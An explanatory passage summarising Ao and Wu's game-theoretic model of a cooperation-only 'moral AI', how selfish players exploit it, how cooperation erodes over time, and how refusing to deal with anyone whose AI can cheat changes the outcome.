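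Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. Nobody can tell who they are, so everyone cheats and gets 1 point. Now suppose people can act through a "moral AI" that can only cooperate, and the other side can see that they are using it. In the model, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt it and can then cooperate with one another, which raises the average for conditional cooperators to about 1.3 points. But selfish people exploit anyone who uses the moral AI and average 2.1.

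Everyone is better off at first, but Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls to one in six, and by then nobody wants the moral AI. Everyone goes back to cheating for 1 point, and fewer people are willing to cooperate than at the start.

The model doesn't specify how long its time steps last, so the decline could take ten years or three centuries. It also leaves out reputation and repeated dealings, which help keep people honest in real life. Its most doubtful assumption for moral reform is that preferences spread according to earnings, since Quakers who gave up slave-owning did not disappear even though slave owners were richer.

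Ao and Wu tested how much the result depends on the technology. If people only sometimes see which AI the other side is using, the decline stops sooner and more cooperators remain. If the moral AI occasionally lets its user cheat, the decline goes further, because a slightly unreliable AI stays attractive for longer.

Letting people refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is free to cheat makes the biggest difference. It creates a stable outcome in which everybody adopts the moral AI and selfish people gain no advantage. Other stable outcomes still favour them, and the model doesn't predict which one a society would reach. The marriage pledges against footbinding relied on a similar refusal. A law that applied to everyone would also remove the advantage of cheating, but the moral AI's users would first have to get it passed.
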